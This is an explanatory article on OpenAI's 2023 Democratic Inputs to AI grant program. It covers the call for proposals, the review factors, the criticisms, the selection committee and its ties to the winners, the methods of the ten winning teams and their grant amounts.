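# How OpenAI chose the ten teams in its Democratic Inputs to AI grant program

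## What OpenAI asked applicants to propose

Democratic Inputs to AI was an OpenAI grant program that paid outside teams to test ways for the public to help set rules for how AI systems behave. OpenAI's nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., funded ten grants of $100,000 each. The program opened on May 25, 2023, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts picked ten teams from nearly 1,000 applications.

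OpenAI wrote in its call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), that no single individual, company or country should dictate how AI behaves. It wanted prototypes of a process for answering questions about what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits set by law, and it hoped to build something larger and more global on the results. In VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?*, Teddy Lee, a product manager at OpenAI, later gave the more modest reason that the company wanted to see what people already working in the field would focus on.

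The grants were small by the standards of the industry. AI engineers' salaries easily topped $100,000 at the time and could exceed $300,000, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI offers US$100,000 grants for ideas on AI governance*. OpenAI announced the grants after its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing on May 16 that lawmakers should consider licensing or registration for sufficiently advanced models. But on the day of the announcement, he was in the news for saying that the European Union's proposed AI law could lead OpenAI to close its operations there, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI offers grants for democratic experiments in AI system rules* (2023) reported.

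### What OpenAI meant by a democratic process

OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a "broadly representative" group exchanges views, deliberates, and then decides on an outcome through a transparent method. Footnotes loosened each part of this definition. A representative group, for example, did not have to mirror the whole population. It might include more members of a minority for a question about that minority, teachers and psychologists for a question about children, or local people for a local question.

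Deliberation is structured discussion in which people hear each other's reasons and may change their views. OpenAI considered it successful if participants came closer to consensus "and/or" understood their differences better, so a group could deliberate well and still be divided. For the decision itself, OpenAI mentioned elections, majority votes, liquid democracy (in which people vote themselves or give their vote to someone they trust) and sortition. Sortition means choosing participants by lottery, as courts choose jurors. Its best-known modern use is the citizens' assembly, where the people chosen deliberate on a public question.

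Applicants could build on known methods or invent new ones. OpenAI named nine projects that had inspired it, including Wikipedia. The one that most influenced the program was Polis (pol.is), an open-source tool for large online consultations. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, explains it with an example consultation on whether cats or dogs make the better pet. Whoever runs the consultation writes some opening statements, such as "Dogs are more loyal". Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to one another, but they can add statements for others to vote on. The software then groups people by how they voted and shows where the groups agree and disagree.

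Participants don't have to be online at the same time, so the method scales to large groups. The largest conversation in Gelauff's collection had 33,547 participants. But after studying 119 conversations, Gelauff concluded that the developer and the convener both shape the results. The software can report only two to five groups, and the convener decides which statements open the conversation, which new ones to admit and whom to invite.

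OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that voting on statements is hardly deliberation, since nobody has to give a reason. Its call for proposals included an invented example of how ChatGPT might make voting more deliberative, reprinted in *Democratic Inputs to AI* (솔웅, 2023), a post on a Korean developer's blog. In the example, a participant is considering how far an AI assistant should adapt to its user's tastes. ChatGPT presents another person's view, that topics such as substance use should stay off limits, and asks for a vote and an explanation. The participant disagrees and is placed in a group of 236,031 people who value individual choice, while another 112,043 want limits. The stated goal is to find a statement that both groups can accept. The participant's first idea duplicates an existing one. The next, which ChatGPT helps to word, is that content for children should meet different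 standards, and it receives 95% agreement.

### The application and the sample questions

Any individual or organization could apply, with or without a background in AI or social science. On the form, applicants described their team, their chosen policy question, their proposed tool, and their plan for running and evaluating the process. The deadline was 9 p.m. Pacific time on June 24, which gave applicants 30 days.

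University researchers could have much less time. Harvard FAS's *OpenAI, Inc. Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), a notice from the university's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, set an internal deadline of June 16, only 22 days after the announcement. Tel Aviv University's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), a listing aimed at faculties from engineering to the humanities, was last updated on June 6, 18 days before OpenAI's deadline. The short schedule presumably helped groups that already had a method or some software.

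OpenAI supplied eight sample policy questions and let teams write their own. It preferred questions that could not be answered with a simple yes or no. One sample question was under what conditions, if any, AI assistants should give medical, financial or legal advice. Another was how varied the people in generated images should be when the prompt is as vague as "a CEO" or "a nurse". A third was whether answers on subjects such as women's rights or LGBTQ rights should depend on the place or culture in which people use the system. The other five were about personalization, the views of public figures, emotional support, the identification of people from photographs, and the kinds of content that developers should restrict.

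All eight are about model behavior, meaning what a system does when someone uses it. OpenAI said it limited the grant to this subject for a practical reason, which was that it could change a model's behavior to fit a group's recommendation and run an A/B test comparing the altered version with the original. It acknowledged that a democratic process could also address economic impact or the distribution of AI's benefits, but it left those subjects out of the grant. It also said it cared less about the answers than about progress in the method. A team could therefore do what OpenAI wanted with an unremarkable policy on medical advice, as long as its method for producing the policy was new and worked.

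### The eight review factors

OpenAI listed eight review factors, the qualities it would look for in an application. Several of them are in tension with each other, and some of these tensions became apparent once the winning teams began work.

For scalability, OpenAI wanted a process that could run online with large numbers of people, and it acknowledged that this would sacrifice some of the benefits of meeting in person. For inclusiveness and representativeness, it asked for a strategy to bring in people of diverse backgrounds, including those who knew little about AI. These goals could conflict, because online recruitment is a cheap way to reach many people but a poor way to reach those who are seldom online. OpenAI's review of the program, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), reported that most teams had serious difficulty recruiting across the digital divide. Some found that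 participants recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, which correlated with greater support for how AI models behave. A process could therefore involve many people and still have a sample biased in favor of AI.

The factor on minority opinions was whether teams would consider unpopular views and give small groups some influence over matters that particularly concerned them. Actionability meant whether anyone could act on what the participants produced, and OpenAI said little more about it. A single clear rule is easier to act on than a description of the participants' disagreements. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, interviewed or emailed members of about half the winning teams, and one team told them that OpenAI preferred principles stating what an AI should or should not do. A minority can then be heard and still be outvoted.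 OpenAI reported that this happened in every session one team held, to a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions.

Robustness covered defenses against trolls and fake accounts. Strict identity checks would help but might put off the wary newcomers whom the inclusiveness factor was meant to bring in. Effective moderation meant including a range of viewpoints, telling useful contributions from off-topic ones, and keeping out the moderator's own biases. Legibility was how easily people could understand and trust the process. An AI moderator is the obvious way to save labor with thousands of participants, and OpenAI encouraged applicants to think about how AI could enhance the process. But some participants in the funded projects were nervous about AI's role in writing policy and wanted to know when and how it was used. Moats and Ganguly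 cite a project in which satisfaction differed by whether people trusted AI, and they suggest that those who don't may need a human moderator.

Finally, applicants had to propose measures of their own success, such as participant satisfaction or shifts in polarization, and OpenAI invited them to invent new ones. However, a team that measured its success by falling polarization would count stubborn dissent as failure, which is hard to reconcile with the factor on minority opinions.

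OpenAI gave no weights or scoring scale for the eight factors. Applicants could not know whether a strong plan for reaching people offline would make up for a weak plan for scaling up, and an outsider cannot rank two proposals from the factors alone.

### Objections to the call

Moats and Ganguly found that the winning projects had notably similar core designs, despite the invitation to be inventive. Nearly all gathered statements from a representative sample, had people vote on them, and used mathematics to find the ones with broad support. They attribute this similarity to a "very directed call", with its demand for scale, its minimum of 500 participants and its Polis-style illustration. They also see unspoken assumptions in the call, including that participation should concern one general-purpose model and end in abstract principles everyone can share.

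To see what a looser brief might turn up, the researchers held a small, informal discussion with teachers in Kolkata, who had ChatGPT write quiz questions. They expected the teachers to complain about Western examples, but one worried instead that students across the country would learn to predict the questions. Although this was one conversation with people found through personal contacts, the worry is real, and a request for rules of model behavior might well have missed it.

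Their explanation for the similarity is plausible, but it isn't the only possible one. The ten winners are a tiny share of the proposals, and a committee that favored Polis could have picked similar ones from a much more varied pool.

*Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* (2025) criticizes the call more bluntly. It comes from an author at the Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation. It argues that OpenAI asked how systems like its own could improve democracy when it should have asked how to develop those systems democratically, and so took AI's place in society for granted. The first criticism misreads the call. OpenAI mainly asked for a way to decide what rules AI should follow, and it encouraged applicants to use AI in the process but did not require it. The claim that OpenAI took AI's place in society for granted holds up better. None of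 the sample questions is about whether a company should build or release a system at all, although OpenAI wrote in the call that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight".

The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *There's a model for democratizing AI*, objected to the program's idea of democracy. As he read it, OpenAI wanted a non-binding process that sought consensus among individual citizens and covered only awkward questions that the company would rather not answer itself and that did not affect its profits. He summarized this as "could we please have democracy, only without the politics?" Farrell thinks of democracy as a contest between organized groups with conflicting interests, in which some win and some lose. His model for AI was the deal that SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, had just won from the film studios after months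 on strike. The actors had used their power to stop work to bargain over the use of AI likenesses, rather than just advising the studios.

The call only partly supports him on consensus. The ChatGPT illustration, with its search for a statement that both camps will accept, fits his description, but OpenAI also accepted better understanding as an alternative to agreement and listed majority voting among the ways to decide. Similarly, *AI and Democratic Publics* (Farrell and Han, 2025) cites the call as defining democracy in terms of deliberation and sortition, though the call mentions sortition only as one option in a footnote. The sample questions support him on profits, since none concerns prices, release dates or who gets the money.

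OpenAI had acknowledged in advance that the experiments were not "(at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions", though it hoped the resulting tools would inform later decisions more directly. It said its efforts complemented government regulation and did not replace it. It also warned applicants against participation washing, which means inviting the public to take part for appearance's sake while giving it no influence. These statements answer the suspicion that the grants were a way to head off new laws, as far as statements of intent can, but they do not answer Farrell's complaint about who holds power over the company in the meantime. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* (2025), Farrell allowed that many people in this field are sincere. He also returned to the words "at least for now", under which any move to binding decisions would come at OpenAI's discretion,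 at no stated date.

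## Who made the choice, and how

The nearly 1,000 applications came from 113 countries, and about 1% of them succeeded. The success rate was this low mainly because there were only ten grants. In 2026 OpenAI's nonprofit, by then called the OpenAI Foundation, received more applications, 1,669, for its People-First AI Fund for American nonprofits. But it made 163 grants, a success rate of 9.8%, according to the grant-search site Granted.

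### Twenty days to choose

OpenAI planned to select and notify the winners by July 14, 20 days after the deadline. To read every application in that time, it had to read about 50 a day, or about 70 per working day. At 15 minutes each, reading them all once would take one person 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. OpenAI seems to have roughly kept to its schedule, since it created the program's code repository on July 20.

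Several readers could have handled the applications by dividing them up. OpenAI's review of the program doesn't explain whether everyone on the committee read every application or whether employees drew up a shortlist first. A shortlist seems more likely, given the hours it would take to read them all. In that case, employees would have rejected most of the applicants before the outside experts saw any applications.

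OpenAI wrote in the review that there were "far more than 10 qualified teams". A joint committee of OpenAI employees and "external experts in democratic governance" chose ten to cover a range of backgrounds and approaches. The winning teams had members from 12 countries, and their fields included law, journalism, peace-building and machine learning.

The committee was therefore putting together a varied set rather than ranking the applications and taking the top ten. If 60 applications were good enough and eight of them proposed video discussions with an AI moderator, the committee might want only one of the eight. The other seven would be rejected, even if every one of them was better than the only qualified proposal for, say, a radio phone-in. Whether a qualified team was chosen depended on who else had applied, which no applicant could know.

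Choosing for variety makes sense in an exploratory program, since OpenAI would have learned little from another version of the same idea. But the eight review factors did not include variety among the winners. The inclusiveness factor concerned the participants a team would recruit, not the mix of teams.

Choosing for variety also gave the committee a lot of discretion, because ten teams can differ by country, profession, method or policy question, and the committee had to decide which differences mattered. Moats and Ganguly noticed similar designs among the winners, so the committee may have cared more about varied backgrounds than varied methods.

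### The outside advisors

A bilingual copy of the call lists Colin Megill, Hélène Landemore and Aviv Ovadya under the call's heading "Application advisory committee". A Japanese blogger posted the copy two days after the announcement, under the title *【和訳】AIのルールはどのように決めるべきなのか* (2023), roughly "How should we decide the rules for AI?"

The three were presumably the external experts on the joint committee that OpenAI later described. But the review names no committee members, so others may also have served on it, or the three may have advised it without having a vote.

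The employees on the committee are harder to identify. In September the teams showed their prototypes to one another, OpenAI staff and outside researchers at an event called Demo Day. In OpenAI's recording of the event, a speaker credits the product manager Teddy Lee and the researcher Tyna Eloundou with pulling the work together. The speaker also credits Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, and Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, with championing the program when it was just an idea. No public source confirms that any of the four sat on the committee, though any of them would have been a natural choice.

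Landemore is a political scientist at Yale who works on deliberative democracy. She has argued for giving assemblies of randomly chosen citizens much of the power that elected politicians now hold. IAI's speaker biography, *Hélène Landemore*, and VentureBeat both describe her as an advisor to the program.

Megill co-founded Polis and brought experience of running consultations with software. *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, a TIME article by Billy Perrigo (2024), reported that Megill was advising OpenAI on technology for finding public consensus about AI rules. In early May 2023, about three weeks before OpenAI published the call, he met seven OpenAI employees at the company's San Francisco headquarters. According to Perrigo, one of them, Zaremba, wanted his help.

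Moats and Ganguly, drawing on the TIME article, trace the program to OpenAI's conversations with Polis. The idea was that digital democracy could make AI more participatory, and AI could take over some of the laborious work of moderating groups and summarizing what people had written.

Ovadya was an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. At Demo Day, an OpenAI employee introduced him as "one of our advisors" and said he had spent much of the past few years helping companies use democratic processes for their own decisions. He kept working with the program after the selection and brought in process cards, the standard documents in which teams described their methods, so he had more to do with the winners than a judge usually does.

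Other people helped OpenAI but have no recorded part in the selection. OpenAI thanked 23 people at the end of the call and 23 at the end of the review, with some overlap. All three advisors are on both lists. The lists also include OpenAI executives and a number of outsiders, such as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. OpenAI did not say what each person had done. Some may only have commented on a draft, so an acknowledgment is not evidence that someone helped choose the winners.

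### Ties between advisors and winners

Ariel Procaccia, a Harvard computer scientist thanked in the call, was on one of the winning teams. His team, Generative Social Choice, used mathematics to pick a few statements that fairly represented many people's opinions. OpenAI had thanked him by May 31, more than three weeks before applications closed. If he had commented on a draft, he would have known about the call earlier than other applicants, which would have helped, since they had only 30 days to apply. Nothing in the public record suggests that he had a say in the selection.

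Ovadya's tie to a winner was closer. The Collective Dialogues team drafted policies for AI assistants using Remesh, a platform where large groups answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. A copy of the Demo Day team list, *openai/democratic-inputs*, includes Ovadya as the team's fourth member, but OpenAI (2023) lists only Andrew Konya, Lisa Schirch and Colin Irwin in the program's code repository.

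The team's own paper largely explains the difference. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) lists Ovadya as its fourth author. But according to its contribution statement, Konya, Irwin and Schirch designed and tested the process, while Ovadya "advised on process design and implementation".

He and Konya had also worked together before the program existed. In 2022 they and two colleagues wrote a paper on elicitation inference. When thousands of people answer a question, each can vote on only a few of the answers, and elicitation inference estimates how they would have voted on the rest. The team relied on this technique in its grant project.

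Konya and colleagues also used bridging-based ranking, which favors answers with support across different groups, and cite Ovadya's 2022 work on it. They cite his 2023 paper on "collective response systems" for the basic format, in which people answer a question and then evaluate each other's answers. OpenAI's call had given applicants nine examples as inspiration, including Collective Response Systems and Polis, so two of the three advisors had their own work on the list.

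The published documents give no date for when Ovadya began to advise the team. The date matters because, if he helped with its application, OpenAI had an advisor with an interest in one of the proposals under review. If he joined after the selection, the committee only had advice from someone who had once written a paper with an applicant, which is common in academic grant-making. The later start is quite possible, since he was already working with all ten teams on their process cards, and that work could easily have led to a larger role with the team that used his ideas.

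Neither Megill nor Landemore is on any of the team lists, but one winning team ran consultations on Megill's software, Polis. Its members came from the British think tank Chatham House and from vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project that uses software to help the public take part in collective decisions. One of them thanked Megill from the stage at Demo Day. Moats and Ganguly describe a second winner, Inclusive.AI, as using a modified Polis setup. Polis is open-source, so its use by a winning team may not have earned Megill any money, but it was good publicity for the tool.

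Neither the call nor the review includes a rule requiring advisors to stay out of decisions about their own collaborators. OpenAI may have had such a rule internally, or the advisors may have recused themselves without one.

The ties could be innocent, because the field was small. Few people in 2023 knew much about both AI and large-scale deliberation, and those who did were likely to have met. *Democratic AI is Possible*, a later paper by Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), has 14 authors, five of whom came from three of the winning teams. This suggests that people in the field knew each other, though some of the five may have met through the grants.

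The Collective Dialogues team also had a record that would have impressed reviewers who didn't know them. Konya and Irwin wrote in 2021 about the use of AI in peacemaking in Libya, where a United Nations envoy held an online dialogue with 1,000 people.

The small field explains the ties, but it does not explain the lack of a published rule, since judges are most likely to know applicants when there are few experts. It is impossible to tell from the winners alone whether connections helped anyone. If two teams with ties to the advisors won, the ties would look decisive if only four such teams had applied, but the result would not be very surprising if 100 had applied, given an overall success rate of 1%.

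### Applicants who did not win

OpenAI's two posts on the program do not list the unsuccessful applicants, but some people put their ideas online. *Democratic AI Constitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is one applicant's initial response to the call. A constitution here is a written set of principles for an AI model to follow. The applicant asked a GPT model to list demographic, political and philosophical groups, pick the five most common and write a constitution from the point of view of each. The model picked millennials, women, conservatives, liberals and environmentalists. It then simulated debates between pairs of groups and merged their constitutions after each debate, aiming to produce a single document.

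The author asked readers to imagine individual voters in place of the groups, and admitted that the model did little more than combine everyone's ideas. In the comments, one reader wanted to ask much more of real people. Another quoted a new paper on Polis that rejected using simulations to replace human participants. The author agreed and suggested letting voters replace steps in the debates.

The LessWrong draft was a poor match for OpenAI's call, which required at least 500 participants. But the author later merged it with an idea from Zachary Robertson, partly to deal with debates that failed to represent people's arguments, and they submitted a joint proposal with other Stanford affiliates. Robertson is not on any of the winning teams. The version that OpenAI turned down may have been much better than the LessWrong draft.

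*Democratic Inputs for OpenAI* contains a fuller plan, written as answers to the application questions. The team, which included students at Harvard and Columbia, proposed "AI Policythons", 60-hour contests in which participants would write policy papers about AI. It hoped to attract 300 people to an event at Harvard and 500 to an online one, and to receive at least 50 papers. GPT-4, judges and other participants would review the papers, and the organizers would look for areas of agreement. The page doesn't record whether the team submitted its answers, but no one from the team is on the list of winners.

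The plan had some obvious weaknesses when judged against the call. The team intended to start mostly with students from top universities, who are far from broadly representative, and include other people later. OpenAI also wanted a public report on a working prototype by October 20, 2023, but the team planned to hold its first online contest that month and wait until November to launch a platform for compiling the papers.

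The answers run to more than 2,000 words, a lot to read at 50 applications a day. OpenAI asked how long each team had worked in the "democratic / consensus-building space" and which earlier projects its members were proudest of. It also asked about noncompete agreements and work for other employers, but the page has no question about ties to the program's advisors. Anyone could apply, but the questions about experience favored teams with a track record in the field, who were also the most likely to know Landemore, Megill or Ovadya.

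## The ten teams that won

OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced the winners when it chose them in July 2023, so the news came from the teams. Rappler, a Philippine news site that won a grant, later wrote that OpenAI had approved its proposal that month. The earliest dated announcement appears to be *OpenAI-funded project aims to represent underserved groups in AI development* (2023), which the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences published in August. The article reported over 800 proposals and a $110,000 grant to the school, whereas OpenAI's figures are nearly 1,000 and $100,000.

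On September 16, Maria Ressa, Rappler's chief executive and a 2021 Nobel Peace Prize winner, launched her team's project at a public summit in Metro Manila. Rappler (2023) described the project as a partnership with OpenAI. Demo Day took place the same month, but OpenAI did not post the recording until November 29. It published a written summary of all ten projects on January 16, 2024, six months after the planned notification date.

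OpenAI names all ten teams and 53 members in the program's code repository, which may not have been public from the start. OpenAI does not appear to have issued a separate list of winners.

### What the teams proposed

At Demo Day, one grantee, apparently from the Democratic Fine-Tuning team, sorted the projects by whether they worked on cases, representation and participation, or aggregation (combining many people's views into one result).

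One winning team, Case Law for AI Policy, worked on cases. Four of its five members were at the University of Washington in Seattle, and the fifth, King Xia, was a law clerk at the Supreme Court of Hawaii. In OpenAI's recorded talk *Collective Alignment* (2024), team member Kevin Feng explained why general rules are not enough. For example, a rule that an AI model should "consider both sides" of a political issue doesn't make clear how to answer a user who asks how the climate policy of Canada's Green Party compares with those of three rival parties. The team therefore collected difficult cases. Experts identified the features that mattered in them, and members of the public varied those features to make new cases and sorted the possible responses by how desirable they were. A model could then use these judgments as a guide in similar cases, as a court uses precedents.

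Four of the other projects were mainly about participation. Deliberation at Scale had 12 members, mostly in the Netherlands, including the founders of the company Dembrane and a co-founder of the Sortition Foundation, which promotes choosing participants by lottery. They built a web app that matched people for small video calls facilitated by an AI system. The team wanted the conversations to be open-ended so that participants could do more than react to prepared statements.

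Rappler's five-member team, which included Ressa, built a chat room called aiDialogue. In it, ChatGPT played a discussion moderator named Rai, asked follow-up questions and turned the answers into proposed rules for AI. Rappler also held focus groups with human moderators, online and in person, partly to include people left behind by technology. It kept the groups small and put people with similar backgrounds together so that it could trace each proposed rule to what participants had said. It also wanted to see whether people express different views in writing than aloud.

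Recursive Public was a partnership of Chatham House in London, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organization based between the United States and Britain. In *Recursive Public*, Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023) write that participants first used Polis to say which questions about AI mattered most. The organizers took a divisive topic to a second, narrower consultation, then used AI and human analysts to summarize the results for OpenAI and the participants. Each consultation was meant to feed into the next, since an agreement about AI could soon be out of date. The second consultation used OpenAI's sample question about human rights and local culture. Participants were divided on whether tools like ChatGPT should reflect religious traditions in very religious countries, with 144 agreeing and 106 disagreeing.

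Ubuntu-AI was a platform for African artists and designers. Ron Eglash at the University of Michigan led the team, which had members at Makerere University in Uganda and the Pan African University. Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues (2023) argue in *Ubuntu-AI* that AI companies may take artists' work without paying, but that artists who keep their work out of AI systems risk becoming invisible. When the team asked an AI-driven website for sample questions about African art, most were about Africa's relevance to Europe, including one about Picasso. Artists uploaded pictures and descriptions of their work, which buyers could pay to license. The team used the OpenAI grant to pay the first contributors, and had distributed over $40,000 when it wrote its interim report. It wanted the artists to eventually own and govern the platform.

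The remaining five projects were mostly about aggregation. The Collective Dialogues team was Andrew Konya, co-founder of Remesh; Lisa Schirch, a professor of peace studies at Notre Dame; and Colin Irwin, a research fellow at the University of Liverpool. AI tools drafted policy clauses from participants' answers on Remesh, experts edited the clauses, and the public voted on the result. At Demo Day the team said this could do in two weeks what might take six months in peacekeeping. It also acknowledged that the high level of agreement might only mean it had picked an uncontentious issue.

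The Aligned team was Ethan Shaotran, Ido Pesok and Sam Jones of Energize AI, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In their project, large numbers of people helped develop guidelines for AI models in real time. To find guidelines that opposing groups supported, the team used an algorithm like the one behind Twitter's Community Notes, which publishes a note only if people who usually disagree agree that it is helpful.

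Joe Edelman, Oliver Klingefjord and Ivan Vendrov developed Democratic Fine-Tuning at the Institute for Meaning Alignment. According to Manifund, a site where projects seek funding, Edelman had co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and Vendrov had worked at Anthropic. The team's chatbot presented a scenario, asked people what they cared about in it and summarized each answer as a "value card". Participants also read stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. These judgments linked the values in a "moral graph", which developers could use to fine-tune a model (train it further). The team thought that people who disagree about abortion, for example, might still agree on some of the values behind their positions.

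Yang Wang and Yun Huang at the University of Illinois led Inclusive.AI, with colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford. The team planned to work with people of color, disabled people, teenagers, older adults and residents of the Global South. It borrowed its voting methods from decentralized autonomous organizations, online groups whose members govern them with digital tokens. One method was quadratic voting, in which a person's votes equal the square root of the tokens they spend. Someone who spends 100 tokens gets ten votes, while 25 people who spend four tokens apiece get 50 votes in total.

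The team also tested different ways of handing out the tokens. In August, the School of Information Sciences described a version that would give most of the tokens to a small group of early adopters. At Demo Day, the team presented unequal shares as a way to help underserved groups, who are usually in the minority and would be outvoted if everyone had the same number. In both versions, someone has to decide in advance who should get extra tokens.

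### How Generative Social Choice chose its statements

The tenth team, Generative Social Choice, had six members, all at Harvard. Its method picks a few representative statements, as the invented example below shows.

Suppose 100 people write down whether an AI assistant should give medical advice, and the team wants five statements to represent their views. Sixty people want advice with a warning attached. Twenty want the assistant to send everyone to a doctor. The other 20 live far from any doctor and want detailed advice without warnings. If the team chose the five most popular statements, all five could be versions of the majority's view, leaving 40 people with no statement they agree with.

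To prevent this, the team used a standard called justified representation, from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Any 20 of the 100 people are a fifth of the total, so they deserve one of the five statements if they can agree on one. The list fails if 20 people could all support some statement but none of them likes anything on the list.

One way to meet the standard is to build the list in five rounds. In each round, the organizer finds the statement with the most support among the people still in the pool, adds it to the list, and removes 20 of its supporters. In the example, the majority gets three statements, which can reflect differences among its members, and the two smaller groups get one each.

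This works for any group of 20 people who all support the same statement. While all of them are in the pool, that statement has 20 supporters, so the statement that wins the round must have at least 20. Everyone removed in that round therefore supports the winner. The pool is empty after five rounds, so one of the rounds must be the first to remove a member of the group, and that person supports a statement on the list.

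Traditional methods apply this standard only to statements that someone has already written, but the 20 people far from a doctor might share a view that nobody had put into words. The team therefore used a language model to read a group's opinions and write a statement that could unite the group. They also used it to predict whether a particular person would agree with a statement they had never seen.

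Paul Gölz explained at Demo Day that the guarantee holds only if the model does what the method requires of it. If it misread the opinions of those 20 people, it could leave them out, and the proof would not reveal the mistake. His colleague Manuel Wüthrich described another problem: the wording of a yes-or-no question affects how many people approve. The team was working on a version with several levels of approval.

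Of OpenAI's eight review factors, the method does best on minority opinions, though a group of 19 in this example would not be guaranteed representation. It does less well on actionability because a fair list of five statements can include two that contradict each other, and a developer would still have to choose between them.

### How varied the winners were

The methods differed more than Moats and Ganguly's account of a common design suggests. Collective Dialogues, Aligned and Recursive Public fit their description fairly well, since all three looked for statements with broad support. But Case Law produced precedents, Democratic Fine-Tuning produced a graph of values, and Ubuntu-AI produced a marketplace. The three categories from Demo Day are also uneven, since only one team clearly worked on cases. The categories overlap too. Recursive Public, for example, recruited several communities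 and combined their votes.

The table shows who led each team and where they were based. The grant amounts come from Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page for grant seekers that compiles data from American tax filings.

| Team | Lead organization | Based in | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | University of Washington | United States | $108,000 |
| Collective Dialogues | Remesh, a company | United States | Not listed |
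| Deliberation at Scale | Dembrane, a company | Netherlands | Not listed |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Institute for Meaning Alignment | United States | $104,000 |
| Aligned | Energize AI, a company | United States | $106,000 |
| Generative Social Choice | Harvard University | United States | $110,000 |
| Inclusive.AI | University of Illinois | United States | $110,000 |
| Rappler's project | Rappler, a news site | Philippines | Not listed |
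| Ubuntu-AI | University of Michigan | United States | $110,000 |
| Recursive Public | Chatham House and vTaiwan | Britain and Taiwan | Not listed |

All six listed winners received more than the advertised $100,000, and neither OpenAI nor Kindora explains the extra money. Kindora dates the grants to 2024, but its dates seem to be a year late. The grants it lists under 2023 add up to $363,333, which matches the total for 2022 in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023.

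The same return shows total grants of $2,641,712 for 2023, $432,046 more than Kindora's list for that year. Kindora lists only American recipients, and OpenAI also reported grants to foreign organizations and individuals. The difference would be enough to pay the four unlisted teams about $108,000 each. However, Kindora also lists a $100,000 "Democratic AI Inputs Grant" to AI to Benefit People, a San Francisco organization whose name matches none of the teams. That organization may have handled the money for one of the four.

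Seven of the ten teams were led from the United States, and none from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Universities led four teams, and technology companies led three. The other three were led by a research institute, a news site, and a think tank working with a civic-technology community. No labor union or other membership organization led a team, although Ubuntu-AI recruited through artists' associations and similar groups.

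OpenAI said the teams had members from 12 countries, but the affiliations on the Demo Day page point to only about seven: the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, the Philippines, Taiwan, Uganda and Turkey. OpenAI may have counted nationality or country of origin, in which case a foreign doctoral student at an American university would add a country to the total.

People applied from 113 countries, so ten teams could not have represented them all. Seven of the winning teams were American, but OpenAI did not publish the number of applications from each country, so we can't tell whether American applicants did unusually well. If 70% of applications came from the United States, seven American winners would be about what chance would produce. If only 20% did, either the committee strongly favored American teams or those teams wrote much better proposals.

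The claim about professional diversity is accurate, but some professions had very few representatives. The peace-builders were Schirch and Irwin, both on the Collective Dialogues team, and the journalists were mostly from Rappler. The lawyers included Xia and Ran Haase, a Dutch member of Deliberation at Scale who had worked for local government. Academic researchers were much more common, and people with Harvard affiliations were on at least three teams.

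### The winners and the review factors

OpenAI preferred online processes, but Rappler held some of its focus groups in person, and Recursive Public met in person in Taiwan with Indigenous people, recent immigrants and officials, among others. This might suggest that the committee did not treat the review factors as pass-or-fail tests, but the evidence is weak because teams could change their plans after they won. In their application for Recursive Public, vTaiwan and Chatham House proposed to hold the public deliberation online, using Polis.

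The same application provides better evidence on inclusiveness, which for OpenAI also meant including people who knew little about AI. The applicants wrote that new users "frequently lack the skills to participate effectively" in a short project, and they planned to recruit mainly from their own networks, among people who already knew how such consultations worked. About half the participants in the international group they eventually recruited said they worked in or around AI.

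The inclusiveness factor, read strictly, would have counted heavily against this plan. But the applicants offered to use a different sample if OpenAI required one, and the application form said OpenAI could advise on finding participants. The committee may have seen recruitment as a problem it could fix later, unlike a weak method or an inexperienced team.

Ubuntu-AI departed even further from the call, which had left out economic questions. According to *Ubuntu-AI*, an article from the University of Michigan's Stamps School of Art & Design, OpenAI asked for deliberation on AI policy, such as which questions a model should refuse. Eglash and his colleague Audrey Bennett proposed to work on democratizing the economics of AI instead, and OpenAI agreed. The article names Bennett as a co-recipient of the grant, but she is not on OpenAI's list of team members.

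The project also shows how doing well on one factor could make a team do worse on another. It could not vet millions of people itself, so to keep out impostors it let artists join only through organizations that could vouch for them. When someone at Demo Day asked how the platform could grow to rival Amazon's marketplace for online labor, a team member acknowledged a tension between scale and authenticity.

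Ubuntu-AI was arguably one of the most original winners, and OpenAI had good reason to make an exception for it. But the call did not say exceptions were possible. Someone with an equally good idea about the economics of AI could have read the rules, concluded the idea was ineligible, and never applied.

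## What the winners had to deliver, and what they published

OpenAI let Ubuntu-AI change the subject, but its grant call set the same basic requirements for every winner. Each team had to build a prototype, involve at least 500 participants, and publish a report on its findings by October 20, 2023. It also had to release any code or other intellectual property it developed for the project under an open-source license, which lets anyone use, change and share the work.

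OpenAI planned to notify the winners on July 14, so the teams had 14 weeks to finish their software, recruit people, run their process and write up the results. The grant came to at most $200 per participant, and less once a team had paid for salaries and software.

For an online process, $200 per person was plenty. The Collective Dialogues team recruited through Prolific, a site where people are paid to take part in research, and offered participants $12 to $15 an hour. Konya and colleagues put the cost of recruitment at $31,195 for 4,700 participants, counting each session separately, or less than $7 each. A team that had to rent rooms, pay for travel or hire interpreters could have quickly spent $200 per person. In its call, OpenAI didn't say how long someone had to take part, so a short survey apparently counted as much as an afternoon's discussion.

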